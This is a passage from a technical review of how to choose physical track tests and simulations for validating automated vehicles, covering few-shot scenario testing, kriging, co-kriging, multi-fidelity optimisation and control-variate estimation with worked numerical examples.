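| Frequency × difficulty | C, G, D |
| Worst failure, most marginal case, safest pass | E, C, A |

Each of the eight cases gets a slot under at least one rule. Choosing by severity uses the whole day on nearly identical cases, with delays between 7.0 and 7.4 seconds, a range that accounts for 4% of crossings. Spreading the delays out uses two slots on cases that will almost certainly pass. Ge and colleagues also conclude, more generally, that finding critical cases quickly and covering the scenario space are both necessary but hard to achieve together.

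For debugging, E, G and C are probably the best choice, since they could expose three different problems. For checking the simulator, E, C and A are more useful, since they give the same mix of failing, marginal and safe cases that Fremont and colleagues took to the track. A team could also choose the test that should provide the most information for its cost, but that requires a statistical model of the results.

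### Few-shot testing

None of those rules provides a way to estimate a failure rate from three track results. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity*, address this problem for testers who can run only five or ten tests, such as government bodies and independent test organisations. Random sampling works badly with so few tests because the estimate depends too much on which cases come up. The researchers therefore choose a fixed set of scenarios in advance.

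Each possible case belongs to the most similar case in the test set, where similarity is one divided by the distance between their parameters. The weight wᵢ of a test case is the total real-world frequency of the cases that belong to it, and the estimated failure rate is

μ̃ = Σ wᵢ · P(A|xᵢ)

In the example, the simulated car fails in D, E, F and G, which make up 12% of crossings. Suppose the team tests B, F and H. A and C are closest to B, while D, E and G are closest to F, so B, F and H get weights of 67%, 12% and 21%. If F is the only test the car fails, the estimated failure rate is 12%, which is correct. If the team instead tests A, F and H, the widely spread set, C is also closest to F. The weight of F rises to 24%, and the estimate is twice the true rate.

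To choose the set before testing the real car, Li and colleagues use surrogate models, which here are approximate models of how different automated cars might perform. They search for the test cases that minimise the largest error across all the models:

minimise over test sets: max over models m of |μ̃ₘ − μₘ|

where μₘ is model m's true failure rate and μ̃ₘ is the estimate from the test set. If the real car behaves like one of the models, its error can't exceed this maximum. They also add a penalty for test cases that behave differently from their neighbours, since such a case represents its neighbourhood poorly.

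Their case study used a car cutting in ahead of the automated one, described by the gap and the closing speed. They report a smaller average error and less variance than with common methods, especially for the smallest test sets. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning*, replaced the hand-made similarity measure with a neural network because the original measure worked less well for some vehicles and scenarios. They tested sets of 5, 10 and 20 cases and allowed the real car's behavior to match any weighted mixture of the models. They proved that the largest error always occurs at one of the unmixed models, so allowing mixtures adds little computation.

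The guarantee depends on the models. If the real car in the example also fails in C, the true failure rate is 24%, but testing B, F and H still gives 12%, and the three results would not reveal the error. Unlike random sampling, a fixed set also lets a manufacturer that knows the five cases tune its car to pass them.

### Cases that the simulator cannot handle

Steimle and colleagues start from a different question. They ask which test cases a simulator can handle validly, and send a case to the real vehicle only when no cheaper method will do. Their method has eight steps:

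1. Find the test benches (simulators, laboratory rigs or vehicles) that can operate the system under test.
2. Check whether each component of those benches is valid for the expected course of the test.
3. Combine the valid components into complete configurations.
4. Work out the cost of each configuration.
5. Choose the cheapest.
6. Run the test.
7. Check whether any component left its range of validity during the run.
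8. If one did, correct the expected course and return to step 2.

The cost of a configuration is a weighted sum over its components e and the criteria c, such as time and money:

K = Σₑ Σ꜀ a꜀ · Kₑ,꜀

where the weights a꜀ add up to one.

In their example, a car controlled by a motorway driving system is travelling at 120 kilometres per hour when another car cuts in 20 metres ahead. The test must use the system's real control computer, so a pure software simulation is ruled out. The remaining options are a laboratory rig that connects the computer to simulated surroundings and uses a simple model of the car's motion, the same rig with a detailed model, and a test vehicle. Experts estimated their costs at three, four and eight respectively.

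Steimle and colleagues illustrate the method with made-up numbers. The engineers expect gentle braking, so they choose the simple model, which is valid for sideways accelerations up to 3 metres per second squared. The system changes lane instead, and its sideways acceleration reaches 3.5. This makes the result invalid, so they repeat the test with the detailed model, which is valid up to 8. If the rig had no detailed model, the case would go to the test vehicle.

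Checking validity after the run is the most useful part, because nobody can be sure beforehand what an automated car will do. A simulated failure that depends on an emergency swerve may lie outside the range over which the tyre model has been checked, and a pass-fail record would not show this.

The weak point is the validity ranges. Steimle and colleagues say that accepted ways of measuring them exist for only some kinds of model, such as some models of vehicle motion, so experts have to estimate the ranges for the others. They add that, strictly, an automated version of the method would have to reject every model without an objectively measured range. Most cases involving simulated cameras or radar would then have to be tested on the real vehicle, and much of the saving would disappear.

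### Separate cases for the simulator and the car

The best scenarios for measuring a simulator's validity with physical tests may not be the best ones for judging the car. In *Model Validation and Scenario Selection for Virtual-Based Homologation of Automated Vehicles*, Riedmaier, Schneider and colleagues (2020) therefore selected a separate set for each purpose. They used a car with a lane-keeping assistant and a test adapted from a United Nations steering regulation, in which the car must follow a bend without touching the lane markings.

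To validate the simulator, the researchers divided the scenario's range of speeds and sideways accelerations into a grid, then looked for bends on two German roads that matched the cells. They chose cells that covered the grid well and had long enough bends, and drove each case several times in simulation and in reality. Randomly chosen real traffic situations would have been hard to repeat, and searching for the worst cases would have left most of the grid empty.

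The car was judged on 62 cases that met the conditions of the regulation, extracted from simulated drives on the same roads at arbitrary speeds. These cases had no matching physical tests, so the simulator's error was estimated from the validation set.

For each validation case, they compared the whole distribution of distances to the lane marking over the repeated runs, keeping errors that made the simulated car look safer apart from errors that made it look worse. They then fitted a regression to predict the error at any speed and acceleration. The cautious estimate of the real distance in a new case is

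y_low = y_sim − ê − g

where y_sim is the simulated distance, ê is the predicted error in the unsafe direction, and g allows for uncertainty in the prediction. The car passes only if y_low is above zero.

The simulator tended to underestimate the car's performance. The simulated car failed seven of the 17 validation cases and the real car failed one, so at least six of the simulated failures were false alarms. Errors that made the car look safer than it was never exceeded four centimetres, while errors that made it look less safe were mostly between 10 and 30 centimetres. The simulated car passed 30 of the 62 cases used to judge the car, and allowing for simulator error changed only one verdict.

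The real runs took place on public roads instead of a closed track, which was possible because a lane-keeping test needs only a bend. A pedestrian scenario would require a track and a dummy for every repetition. The error estimate also relies on a smooth trend between the tested cells. That assumption is reasonable for a car's position in a bend, but less so for a perception fault that appears at one sun angle and disappears at the next.

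### When the worst cases are simulator errors

If Riedmaier and colleagues had physically tested only the seven simulated failures, they would have spent nearly all of their driving on false alarms. The same objection applies to choosing scenarios by severity in general, because the worst simulated cases include the ones in which the simulator is most wrong.

It applies even to a simulator that is right on average. Suppose that the real margins in a scenario average eight metres with a standard deviation of three, and that the simulator adds a random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate of the real margin in a case with a simulated margin of −1 metre is

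8 + [3² / (3² + 1.5²)] × (−1 − 8) = +0.8 metres

The real car would fail this case only about 28% of the time. Real failures are rare in this scenario, so simulation error often contributes to a simulated failure. The chances of failure in the eight-case example do not account for this effect, so the figures for D, E and F are too high.

Automated searches can make the problem worse, because a search for the lowest score will favor scenarios in which a simulation flaw lowers the score. The models of other road users are a likely source of such flaws. *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture* notes that simulations often model the tested vehicle in detail but use simplified agents for other road users. A search may therefore find a crash that happens only because a simulated driver does something no human would.

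A team can reserve some track slots for cases that passed in simulation, to look for failures the simulation missed. Measuring how often it misses them would take hundreds of randomly chosen passes, so a team with few slots does better to test passes close to the boundary between passing and failing. These are more likely to reveal a missed failure, though they can't provide a rate for the whole scenario. A team with ten slots might reasonably use three or four on passes, mostly marginal ones, and accept that it will confirm fewer failures.

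Another approach is to send a failure to the track only if it occurs in several simulators. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tried this with three lane-keeping systems and three simulators, BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. Their method, MultiSim, runs every road in two simulators and searches for roads on which the car fails in both by a similar amount. They then ran a sample of the failures five times in the third simulator and counted a failure as valid only if the car failed all five times.

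On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for an earlier method that searches in two simulators separately and combines the results, and 47% for searching in a single simulator. Part of the advantage over a single simulator comes from how Sorokin and colleagues checked the results. A failure from a single simulator had to recur in two others, while a MultiSim failure had already occurred in two and had to recur in only one more. Single simulators also found more failures in total, so MultiSim's main benefit was fewer false alarms.

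The results depended heavily on which simulators were paired. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures found were valid for one driving system and about 25% for another. Identifying the best pair required running the third simulator too.

Sorokin and colleagues judged validity with another simulator, not a real vehicle. Simulators can share errors. Udacity and Donkey, for example, both use the Unity game engine and treat cars as rigid bodies. Requiring simulators to agree can also discard a real failure that only the most accurate one reproduces. A team could therefore reserve a track slot for a case on which its simulators disagree, since the real car's result would show which simulator to trust in that case.

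## How can a statistical model pick the next physical test?

The selection rules described so far fix the list of track cases before anyone has driven one. But engineers can learn about similar cases from each run. If the real car brakes late when the pedestrian sets off after seven seconds, it will probably brake late after 7.2 seconds too, so the crew can use the next slot for a less similar case. To choose tests this way, a team needs a surrogate model that predicts the result of every untested case and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The usual choice is kriging, also known as Gaussian-process regression.

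### Predictions with error bars

Kriging assumes that similar test cases have similar results. Engineers set β, the safety margin they expect in a case they know nothing about, and τ, the standard deviation of margins around β. They also need a formula for how closely the results of two cases x and x′ are correlated, typically

r(x, x′) = exp(−θ‖x − x′‖²)

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between their parameters. The correlation is one for identical cases and falls towards zero as they move apart, faster if θ is large.

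Suppose the team has run some cases on the track, with results Y. Let R be the matrix of correlations between those cases, and r(x) the list of correlations between a new case x and each of them. The prediction for x is a normal distribution with

mean μ(x) = β + r(x)ᵀ R⁻¹ (Y − β)

variance s²(x) = τ² [1 − r(x)ᵀ R⁻¹ r(x)]

The mean starts at β and moves towards the results of nearby tests. The R⁻¹ term keeps two nearly identical tests from counting twice. The variance is zero at a tested case and approaches τ² far from all tested cases.

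For an example with invented numbers, take the pedestrian's delay as the only parameter. The engineers expect a margin of two metres, with a standard deviation of two metres, and choose θ so that cases two seconds apart have a correlation of 0.5. They run two track tests. With a delay of four seconds the margin is +3 metres, and with a delay of eight seconds it is −1 metre, a failure. The formulas then give these predictions:

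| Delay (s) | Predicted margin (m) | Standard deviation (m) | Chance of failing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (tested) | +3.0 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | +2.4 | 1.0 | 1% |
| 6 | +1.1 | 1.5 | 23% |
| 7 | −0.3 | 1.0 | 63% |
| 8 (tested) | −1.0 | 0 | 100% |
| 12 | +1.8 | 2.0 | 18% |

At 12 seconds the prediction is 18%, almost back to its starting value, mostly because of a lack of data. The 63% prediction at seven seconds comes from a failure one second away.

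### Information gain

In this table, the seven-second delay has the most uncertain outcome, but testing it will barely change the estimated failure rate if pedestrians hardly ever wait that long. In *Sequential Experimentation to Efficiently Test Automated Vehicles*, Huang, Lam and Zhao (2017) proposed a rule for choosing the next test that also considers how often each case occurs, with the aim of reducing the number of track runs. They designed it for a government tester who doesn't know how the car's software works and has to find out by driving the car.

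With p(x) again standing for the share of real situations that match case x, the estimated failure rate is

p̂ = Σ p(x) · Φ(−μ(x) / s(x))

The information gain of a test is the expected squared change in this estimate:

IG(x) = E[(p̂ − p̂ₓ)²]

where p̂ₓ is the estimate after testing x. Nobody knows the result in advance, but kriging supplies a distribution for it. A computer can draw possible results from that distribution, update the model with each one and average the squared changes. The crew runs the case with the largest gain, adds the real result to the data and repeats the calculation.

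Huang and colleagues illustrated the rule with a car that cuts in ahead of the automated one, counting any gap under two metres as a failure. In one candidate test, the car cuts in two metres ahead and the gap closes at about 0.9 metres per second. The model gave nearly even odds of failure, but the test's information gain was only 3 × 10⁻¹¹ because drivers almost never cut in like that. For a gentler case, ten metres ahead and closing at half a metre per second, the prediction was slightly more certain, but the gain was 0.0082. The example also shows how little information the model has, since an engineer could tell without any test that a gap that starts at two metres and is shrinking will break a two-metre limit.

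Their companion paper, *Towards Affordable On-track Testing for Autonomous Vehicle* (2017), suggests how many tests an accurate model might need. The researchers fitted a model to 685 cases and compared its predictions with 5,000 others, five of which were failures. The model identified three or four of the five, depending on θ, and raised no false alarms. The researchers had used the same 5,000 cases to choose θ, so this was not an independent test. At the GoMentum crew's pace, 685 track tests would take 114 to 171 hours. Despite their titles, neither paper involved a track, and the automated car was simulated, with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking.

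### Adding the simulator

Kriging on track results alone ignores the thousands of simulated runs that a hybrid team already has. Pooling the two sets of results would be a mistake, because a simulated margin isn't a measurement of the real one. *Synthesis of Different Autonomous Vehicles Test Approaches* (Huang, Arief and colleagues, 2018) adapted an existing method, co-kriging, which combines both sets of results but models the simulator and its error separately.

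Write the real margin g(x) as the simulated margin h(x) plus a difference d(x):

g(x) = h(x) + d(x)

Engineers fit one kriging model to all the simulated runs, which gives a mean μₕ and a variance sₕ². They then take the paired runs, subtract each simulated margin from the real one, and fit a second model to the differences, with mean μ_d and variance s_d². If the two models are independent, their sum is again a normal distribution, with

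mean μₕ(x) + μ_d(x)

variance sₕ²(x) + s_d²(x)

In the pedestrian example, suppose the simulated margins were +3.5 metres at four seconds and zero at eight. The real margins were +3 and −1, so the differences are −0.5 and −1. The engineers expect no difference on average, with a standard deviation of one metre, and keep the same θ. The model of the differences then predicts −0.7 metres at six seconds. If the simulator gives a margin of +0.6 metres there, adding this to the predicted difference gives −0.1 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The chance of failing is 56%, compared with 23% from the track results alone.

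The standard deviation fell from 1.5 to 0.7 metres only because the engineers assumed that the simulator's error varies half as much as the margin. If they had assumed that it varies just as much, the simulator would have changed the prediction without making it more certain.

The method also works with more than two kinds of test. Huang and colleagues rank public-road tests highest, followed by track tests with virtual traffic, pure simulation, and old results from earlier software or similar cars. They fit one model to the lowest level and another to each step up, then add the models together.

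### One track run or 500 simulations

With co-kriging, the next test can be a simulation or a track run. Huang and colleagues choose the case x and the type of test t with the highest information gain per unit of cost:

maximise over x and t: IG(x, t) / C(x, t)

The expected squared change in an estimate equals the expected fall in its variance, so a model can use variances to choose the next test. Suppose the estimated failure rate has a variance of 52 squared percentage points, of which 36 come from cases nobody has simulated and 16 from uncertainty about the simulator's error. A simulation costs one unit and removes a tenth of what remains of the 36. A track run costs 500 units and removes ten of the 16.

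The first simulation has a gain of 3.6 per unit of cost, against 10/500 = 0.02 for the track run, so the team simulates. Each further simulation removes less than the one before. After 50 simulations, the next would gain just under 0.02, so under the rule the team switches to the track. By then, simulation can remove at most about 0.2 of the original 36. Another 500 simulations would cost as much as the track run but remove no more than that 0.2, while the track run removes 10.

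The switch depends on the value of 16, which the engineers have to assume until they have paired runs. If they overrate their simulator and enter a much smaller number, the rule postpones the runs that would correct their assumption.

### Numerical results without a track

Huang and colleagues tested co-kriging on two problems. In the first, the true result was a bell-shaped curve from −5 to 5, and two other formulas served as a good and a poor simulator. Kriging on four true values had a mean squared error of 0.0572. Adding seven values from the good simulator cut this to 0.0093, and then adding 21 from the poor one cut it to 0.0087. Nearly all of the improvement came from the good simulator, but the poor one helped at the edge of the range, where there was no better data. With the four true values alone, the 95% interval missed the true curve over about 40% of the range; error bars from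 so few tests depend more on the engineers' assumptions than on the data.

The second problem was the lane change, with the other car's speed, the closing speed and the gap as parameters. Adding low-fidelity data reduced the mean squared error in the predicted smallest gap from 3.39 to 2.38, so the typical error fell from about 1.8 metres to about 1.5.

This experiment did not use a test track either. The "real" data were computed values for 500 cases. The lower-fidelity data were the same kind of values for 1,000 cases, including those 500, with random noise of up to half a metre added. The comparison therefore shows that adding 500 nearly correct results improves a prediction, as expected. A real simulator's errors are more likely to be systematic, such as brakes that always respond too quickly. Both problems also used fixed sets of cases, so neither tested the rule for choosing between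 a simulation and a track run.

### Hardware runs that correct a simulator

In *Efficient Learning of Vehicle Controller Parameters via Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, a Volkswagen team (Zhao, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2025) later used co-kriging to search for the best settings for a steering controller in a real Golf GTI. Bayesian optimisation is a search that uses a surrogate model to choose each new test, and it is multi-fidelity if it combines tests of differing accuracy, such as simulations and real drives. The team's version of co-kriging multiplies the simulated result by a factor ρ before adding the difference, so if simulated values are all twice the real ones, a ρ of 0.5 corrects them.

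They ran 80 simulations, then tried 17 combinations of six settings on an oval track. The best combination scored 27% better than settings that engineers had tuned by hand, and 9% better than the best settings from simulation. It was the first combination they tried, which the method had chosen using only simulated data. Track results could correct the model during the other 16 runs, but none of those runs scored higher. The car failed to complete the lap in five of the 17 runs, which hindered the tuning but would have been the useful results in a search for failures.

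In *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024) searched for failures on a one-tenth-scale racing car by varying its speed and the width of the curves it drove. After simulating a grid of 900 cases, they made all 30 physical runs in the region where the simulated car had not failed, because those runs could reveal failures that the simulation had missed. They spread the first 20 runs across this region, then chose each of the last ten from the part that the updated model still predicted to be safe, as far as possible from earlier tests.

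They then checked the model on 20 random physical runs, 11 of which were failures. A model based on simulation alone had predicted four of the failures (36%), and the corrected one predicted all 11, a result still compatible with a true rate as low as 72%. The simulator had left out how the real car slides at high speed, so the real car began to fail at much lower speeds than the simulated one. In a second experiment, with a robot arm and 20 physical runs, the share of failures predicted rose from 11% to 89%, but the share of safe cases predicted correctly fell from 91% to 82%.

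This is the clearest evidence that a few physical runs can correct a simulator's map of failures, but it comes from a model car with two parameters and one large, regular simulation error. The method also does little to remove false alarms, because the researchers accepted the simulated failures without checking them.

Most other recent work has replaced the physical test with something cheaper. In *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024) describe a Waymo method that, using data from real-world driving, found ten times as many problems as random or importance sampling. The method also estimated how often problems occur, with one-fifteenth the variance of random sampling.

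*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) selects cases for a target test using results from a substitute test that is easier to run. Its method corrects the substitute results separately in each neighbourhood of similar cases and favours cases unlike those already tested. The method found up to twice as many failures as those it was compared with, including Waymo's. The only physical tests used a four-legged robot, with a budget of 30 runs. The driving experiments used recorded data and simulation. In one task, the target test was to find vehicles in real camera images, and the substitute was to find them in synthetic copies of the same scenes. With the substitute results, 24% of the selected cases were failures, compared with 14% when the model made the same number of predictions without them.

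### Many parameters

The published successes on hardware involve two to six parameters. Kriging becomes much harder with more parameters because its correlation formula multiplies the similarities for each one. If a difference in one parameter reduces the correlation between two cases to 0.5, an equivalent difference in each of ten parameters reduces it to 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Testing one case then gives almost no information about the other.

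*Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues, 2026) cites a limit of about 20 parameters for Gaussian processes. Its scenarios, which include road layouts and up to 40 other vehicles, have 461 parameters, so the team also tried other kinds of surrogate model. Parashar and colleagues report that Waymo's method, which uses a Gaussian process, deteriorated in a task with 384 parameters and 170 expensive tests. Parashar's team used neural networks instead.

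Osikowicz and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, lowering the frame rate in some runs to reduce computation. They found that the standard multi-fidelity method relied too heavily on these runs early on and could settle on misleading cases, so they ran a fixed share of tests at the highest frame rate. Their method was 16.8% more efficient than ordinary Bayesian optimisation. A hybrid team could similarly reserve some track runs regardless of the information gain. Such a team would be more tempted to keep simulating, because a track run costs hundreds of times as much as a simulation, while the frame rates differed in cost by only a few times.

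A team can reduce the number of parameters by leaving some out, but then the search can't find failures that depend on them. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) notes that multi-fidelity methods assume somebody has already defined the parameters. For example, if road wetness isn't a parameter, kriging can't show that the car skids in the rain.

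### Abrupt boundaries and noisy tests

Kriging with the correlation formula above produces smooth curves, but a car's behaviour can change abruptly. Suppose emergency braking activates whenever the pedestrian sets off within 7.5 seconds, but never later. One case could then end with a margin of +3 metres and a nearly identical one with a collision. The model would fit a slope between the tests on either side, so its predictions near the 7.5-second cutoff would be wrong. A larger θ allows steeper changes, but each test then covers fewer neighbouring cases.

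The basic formulas also assume that every track result is exact, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. In practice, results vary between runs of the same case, for instance with the dummy's timing. The standard remedy is to add the variance of this noise, σ², to the model by replacing R with R + (σ²/τ²)I, where I is the identity matrix. If repeated runs in the pedestrian example vary with a standard deviation of one metre, the uncertainty at the tested eight-second delay is then 0.9 metres instead of zero. Repeating a test can therefore be worthwhile, which is never the case in the error-free model.

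### An irregular reality gap

Co-kriging works best when the simulator's errors follow a regular pattern. If the simulated brakes always respond 0.2 seconds too soon, a few paired runs are enough to correct every case. If the error is irregular, such as a perception fault that depends on the sun's angle, each track run may correct the simulator's result only for the scenario tested.

Parashar and colleagues found that, in the driving task with 384 parameters, low-fidelity and high-fidelity results had a correlation of only about 0.15 in the regions where failures occurred. Their method automatically gives less weight to low-fidelity results when the correlation is weak, so here it gave them almost no weight and they added little. In the camera task, the correlation was about 0.5 and the benefit was clearer.

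*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern between low-fidelity and high-fidelity simulators. The two agreed on 78.5% of cases for one driving system and 62.3% for another, but most of the agreement was on cases that the car passed, and the disagreements were concentrated in dangerous situations. This is a problem for co-kriging, which treats the simulator's error as independent of the simulated margin. If errors are larger where margins are small, the model will be overconfident about the most dangerous cases.

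SimFusion predicts whether two simulators will agree, instead of predicting the margin. It learns this from 592 paired simulations, then runs a case in the faster simulator if the predicted chance of agreement is above 80% and in the detailed one otherwise. It found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone in the same time. Much of this gain came from using two simulators rather than from choosing well between them. In a motorway scenario, the detailed simulator alone found 16 failures on average and SimFusion found 44. SimFusion's reported advantage over choosing a simulator at random was 22%, which implies that random choice found about 36.

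When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of cases that had passed in the less detailed simulator, 16% failed in the detailed one in the motorway scenario and 20% in the scenario with a pedestrian crossing the road. These figures measure the gap between two simulators, because the study did not use a physical vehicle. A team using the same approach with a track would need paired physical runs to learn where it can trust its simulator, and 592 such runs would take about 100 to 150 hours at the GoMentum pace.

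## How much real testing can simulation replace in estimating safety?

A team that has found ten failures on the track still doesn't know how often the car fails. Suppose it simulates two cars in the same 10,000 crossings, sampled in proportion to how often they occur in real traffic. Car A fails in 20 of them and car B in 600. The team takes 20 simulated failures for each car to the track, and ten recur. The track results are the same for both cars, but if half of each car's simulated failures are real and the simulation missed none, car A would actually fail in ten of the 10,000 crossings and car B in 300.

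To turn the 50% failure rate on the track into a failure rate for the car, the team also needs to know how common the simulated failures are and how many failures the simulation missed.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a competency test in which a car has to pass every chosen case. They estimate the crash rate from a separate test in simulated traffic. Sinha and colleagues wanted one method that could both find failures and estimate their rate, because methods that build rate estimates around known failures are poor at finding new ones.

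### Control variates

Suppose the team wants to know the car's average closest distance to a pedestrian. It draws some crossings at random from the traffic the car will meet and runs each one both physically and in simulation. The real distances average 6.0 metres and the simulated ones 7.0. The team then simulates many more crossings, drawn the same way, and their closest distances average 6.5 metres.

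The paired crossings were evidently a little easier than usual, since their simulated distances were half a metre longer on average. If real distances rise by 0.8 metres for every simulated metre, the real average should come down by 0.4 metres, to 5.6 metres.

A simulator that added two metres to every distance would give averages of 9.0 and 8.5, and the same correction. In *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*, Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026) make the same general point that models that need little computation can be wrong by a consistent amount and still be useful, as long as their results rise and fall with those of accurate models.

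The simulated distance here is a control variate, a cheap measurement that makes the estimate of an expensive one more precise. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, a paper from NVIDIA, Harvard and Stanford, apply the method to robots and cars. With n paired runs and k extra simulations, their estimate is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ

where F is a real result, G the simulated result of the same case, G′ the result of an extra simulation, and β the size of the adjustment (0.8 in the example). G and G′ have the same average in the long run, so the two β terms cancel and the estimate is unbiased for any fixed β.

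The choice of β affects only the precision. Since the extra simulations are independent of the paired runs, the variance is

Var(μ̂) = (1/n) Var(F − βG) + (β²/k) Var(G)

Expanding the first term and setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the best value:

β = [k / (n + k)] · Cov(F, G) / Var(G)

Putting this back into the variance leaves

Var(μ̂) = (Var(F) / n) · [1 − ρ² k / (n + k)]

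where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. The same formula is easier to interpret when rearranged:

Var(μ̂) = Var(F) · [(1 − ρ²) / n + ρ² / (n + k)]

Simulation can account for a share ρ² of the variation in real results, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. Running more simulations reduces the error from that share, but reducing the rest of the error requires more real runs.

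### The limit on savings

With unlimited simulations, the second term disappears and the variance falls to (1 − ρ²) times what the real runs alone would give. Simulation can therefore reduce the number of real runs needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²).

| Correlation | Largest possible saving | Real runs needed to match 100 | Saving with five extra simulations per real run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
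| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 75 | 1.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.0 times | 51 | 1.7 times |
| 0.9 | 5.3 times | 19 | 3.1 times |
| 0.95 | 10.3 times | 10 | 4.0 times |

A correlation of 0.7 between simulated and real results only halves the real testing needed. Most of the benefit comes at high correlations, where going from 0.9 to 0.95 nearly doubles the largest possible saving. A team with a mediocre simulator would therefore gain more from improving it than from running it more often. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, likewise observe that cheap simulation doesn't bring proportional gains while real data remain scarce.

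Luo and colleagues also work out how to divide a budget. If a real run costs c times as much as a simulation, the best number of simulations per real run, including the paired one, is

√c · ρ / √(1 − ρ²)

If a track run costs as much as 500 simulations and the correlation is 0.9, the team should run about 46 simulations per track run. Testing would then cost 4.4 times less than with track runs alone, excluding the cost of building the digital twin.

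### 138 drives in place of 807

Luo and colleagues tested the method on recordings of an end-to-end driving system on public roads. They rebuilt 138 intersection events in a simulator that can show a recorded scene from new camera positions. Each simulation replayed two seconds of the recording, then let the driving system control the car for eight seconds. The researchers measured the distance to the nearest vehicle in the real and simulated versions, then added 781 simulations that had no real counterpart.

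Adding simulation cut the variance of the estimated average by 82.9%, from 1.0374 to 0.1776. Without simulation, the same precision would have taken 807 real events, nearly six times as many. The standard error fell from 1.02 to 0.42 (presumably in metres), and the estimate moved from 10.6 to 9.6. For the other three combinations of measure and road type, the variance fell by between 69.5% and 81.7%.

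The paper gives the correlation for the intersection result as 0.995, which doesn't quite match the 82.9% reduction in variance. With 138 pairs and 781 extra simulations, that correlation would reduce the variance by 84.1%, while a reduction of 82.9% would require a correlation of about 0.988. The discrepancy may arise because the researchers estimated the variances from their samples, while the formula assumes that paired and extra simulations vary equally. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, since even a perfect correlation would have reduced the variance by only 85.0% with so few extra simulations.

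The results for lane position on curvy roads contain a clearer error. The printed variances, 0.0038 and 0.0003, imply a 92% reduction, which is above the formula's maximum for the number of simulations used. The paper reports a 74.3% reduction, which would fit a final variance of about 0.0010.

It is much less certain how much of the sixfold saving would carry over to a test track. The simulated and real cars began each event in the same recorded situation and had only eight seconds to diverge. At GoMentum, the crew had to reproduce a simulated crossing with a hand-triggered dummy, and the simulated and track trajectories ended up at least five units apart. Nobody appears to have measured the correlation for a comparable set of track replays.

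The formula also requires the real runs to be a random sample of the conditions the car will meet, but hybrid testing deliberately selects difficult cases. Suppose the simulator overstates distances by two metres in hard crossings, which make up a tenth of all crossings, and is accurate in the rest. Its average error is 0.2 metres, but a team that pairs real and simulated runs only for hard crossings, and takes β as one, would subtract two metres from the simulated average for all crossings.

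An average distance of 9.6 metres is also weak evidence about crashes, because a car could keep generous distances on nearly every drive and still hit someone on one drive in a thousand. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this limit and stress that their method covers only one part of safety validation.

### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians developed a closely related method, prediction-powered inference, to combine many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. In its basic form, β is one, so the estimate is the average simulated result plus the average difference between real and simulated results in the paired runs.

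Fixing β at one makes the method simpler but riskier. It helps only if the differences vary less than the real results do, which means that

ρ > σ_G / (2σ_F)

where σ_G and σ_F are the standard deviations of the simulated and real results. If these are equal, a correlation below 0.5 makes the estimate worse than ignoring the simulator.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used the method on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. They ran 60 paired trials and up to 2,100 extra simulations. The method reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 25% for one control policy, where the correlation was 0.70, and by just over 20% for another, where it was 0.59.

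These savings are smaller than the table above would suggest. For the first policy, the differences had about half the variance of the real scores, so one might expect to save nearly half the trials. Badithela and colleagues probably gave up much of that saving to get confidence intervals that are valid in small samples. They argue that the intervals in *Sim2Val* are not, because they rely on a variance estimated from the same few pairs. On artificial data with 100 pairs, the *Sim2Val* intervals were sometimes narrower than theirs, but then contained the true average less often than they should have, so a regulator would have good reason to prefer the smaller saving.

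If simulated and real results correlate poorly, engineers can train a model to predict the real result from the simulated one and other details of the case, then use its predictions as the control variate. Luo and colleagues tried this with a four-legged robot whose simulated and real errors in following speed commands had a correlation of 0.07. The simulator alone reduced the variance by 0.3%. After they used 50 of the 200 paired runs to train the model, the correlation rose to 0.62, but the variance was only about 6% lower.

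The paper says that matching this without simulation would take 38% more real tests. That figure appears to compare 200 runs with the 145 that the formula requires at the higher correlation, leaving out the runs used for training. A 6% fall in variance is equivalent to roughly 6% more tests, or about 13 runs.

A follow-up paper, *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026), removed the need for pairs. The researchers trained the model on other data as well, such as drives in another country or results from older software, and corrected its errors using real results from the target conditions. The final estimate still requires random samples from those conditions. Using American data to help estimate performance in Germany reduced the variance of the estimate by 15 to 20%. Using results from five earlier versions of a driving system reduced it by 38.4%, the same reduction as running 1.6 times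 as many tests.

The German driving experiment compared planned paths with recorded ones, and the other used a detailed simulation in place of reality, so neither measured how a physical car behaved under the system's control. Most of the work on real hardware uses robot arms. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), for example, pairs real robot-arm trials with reconstructed scenes. For cars, the 138 intersection events are still the best evidence.

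### Rare crashes

A crash rate is also an average, where each run counts as one if it ends in a crash and zero otherwise. The control-variate formula therefore still applies, but a high correlation is much harder to reach.

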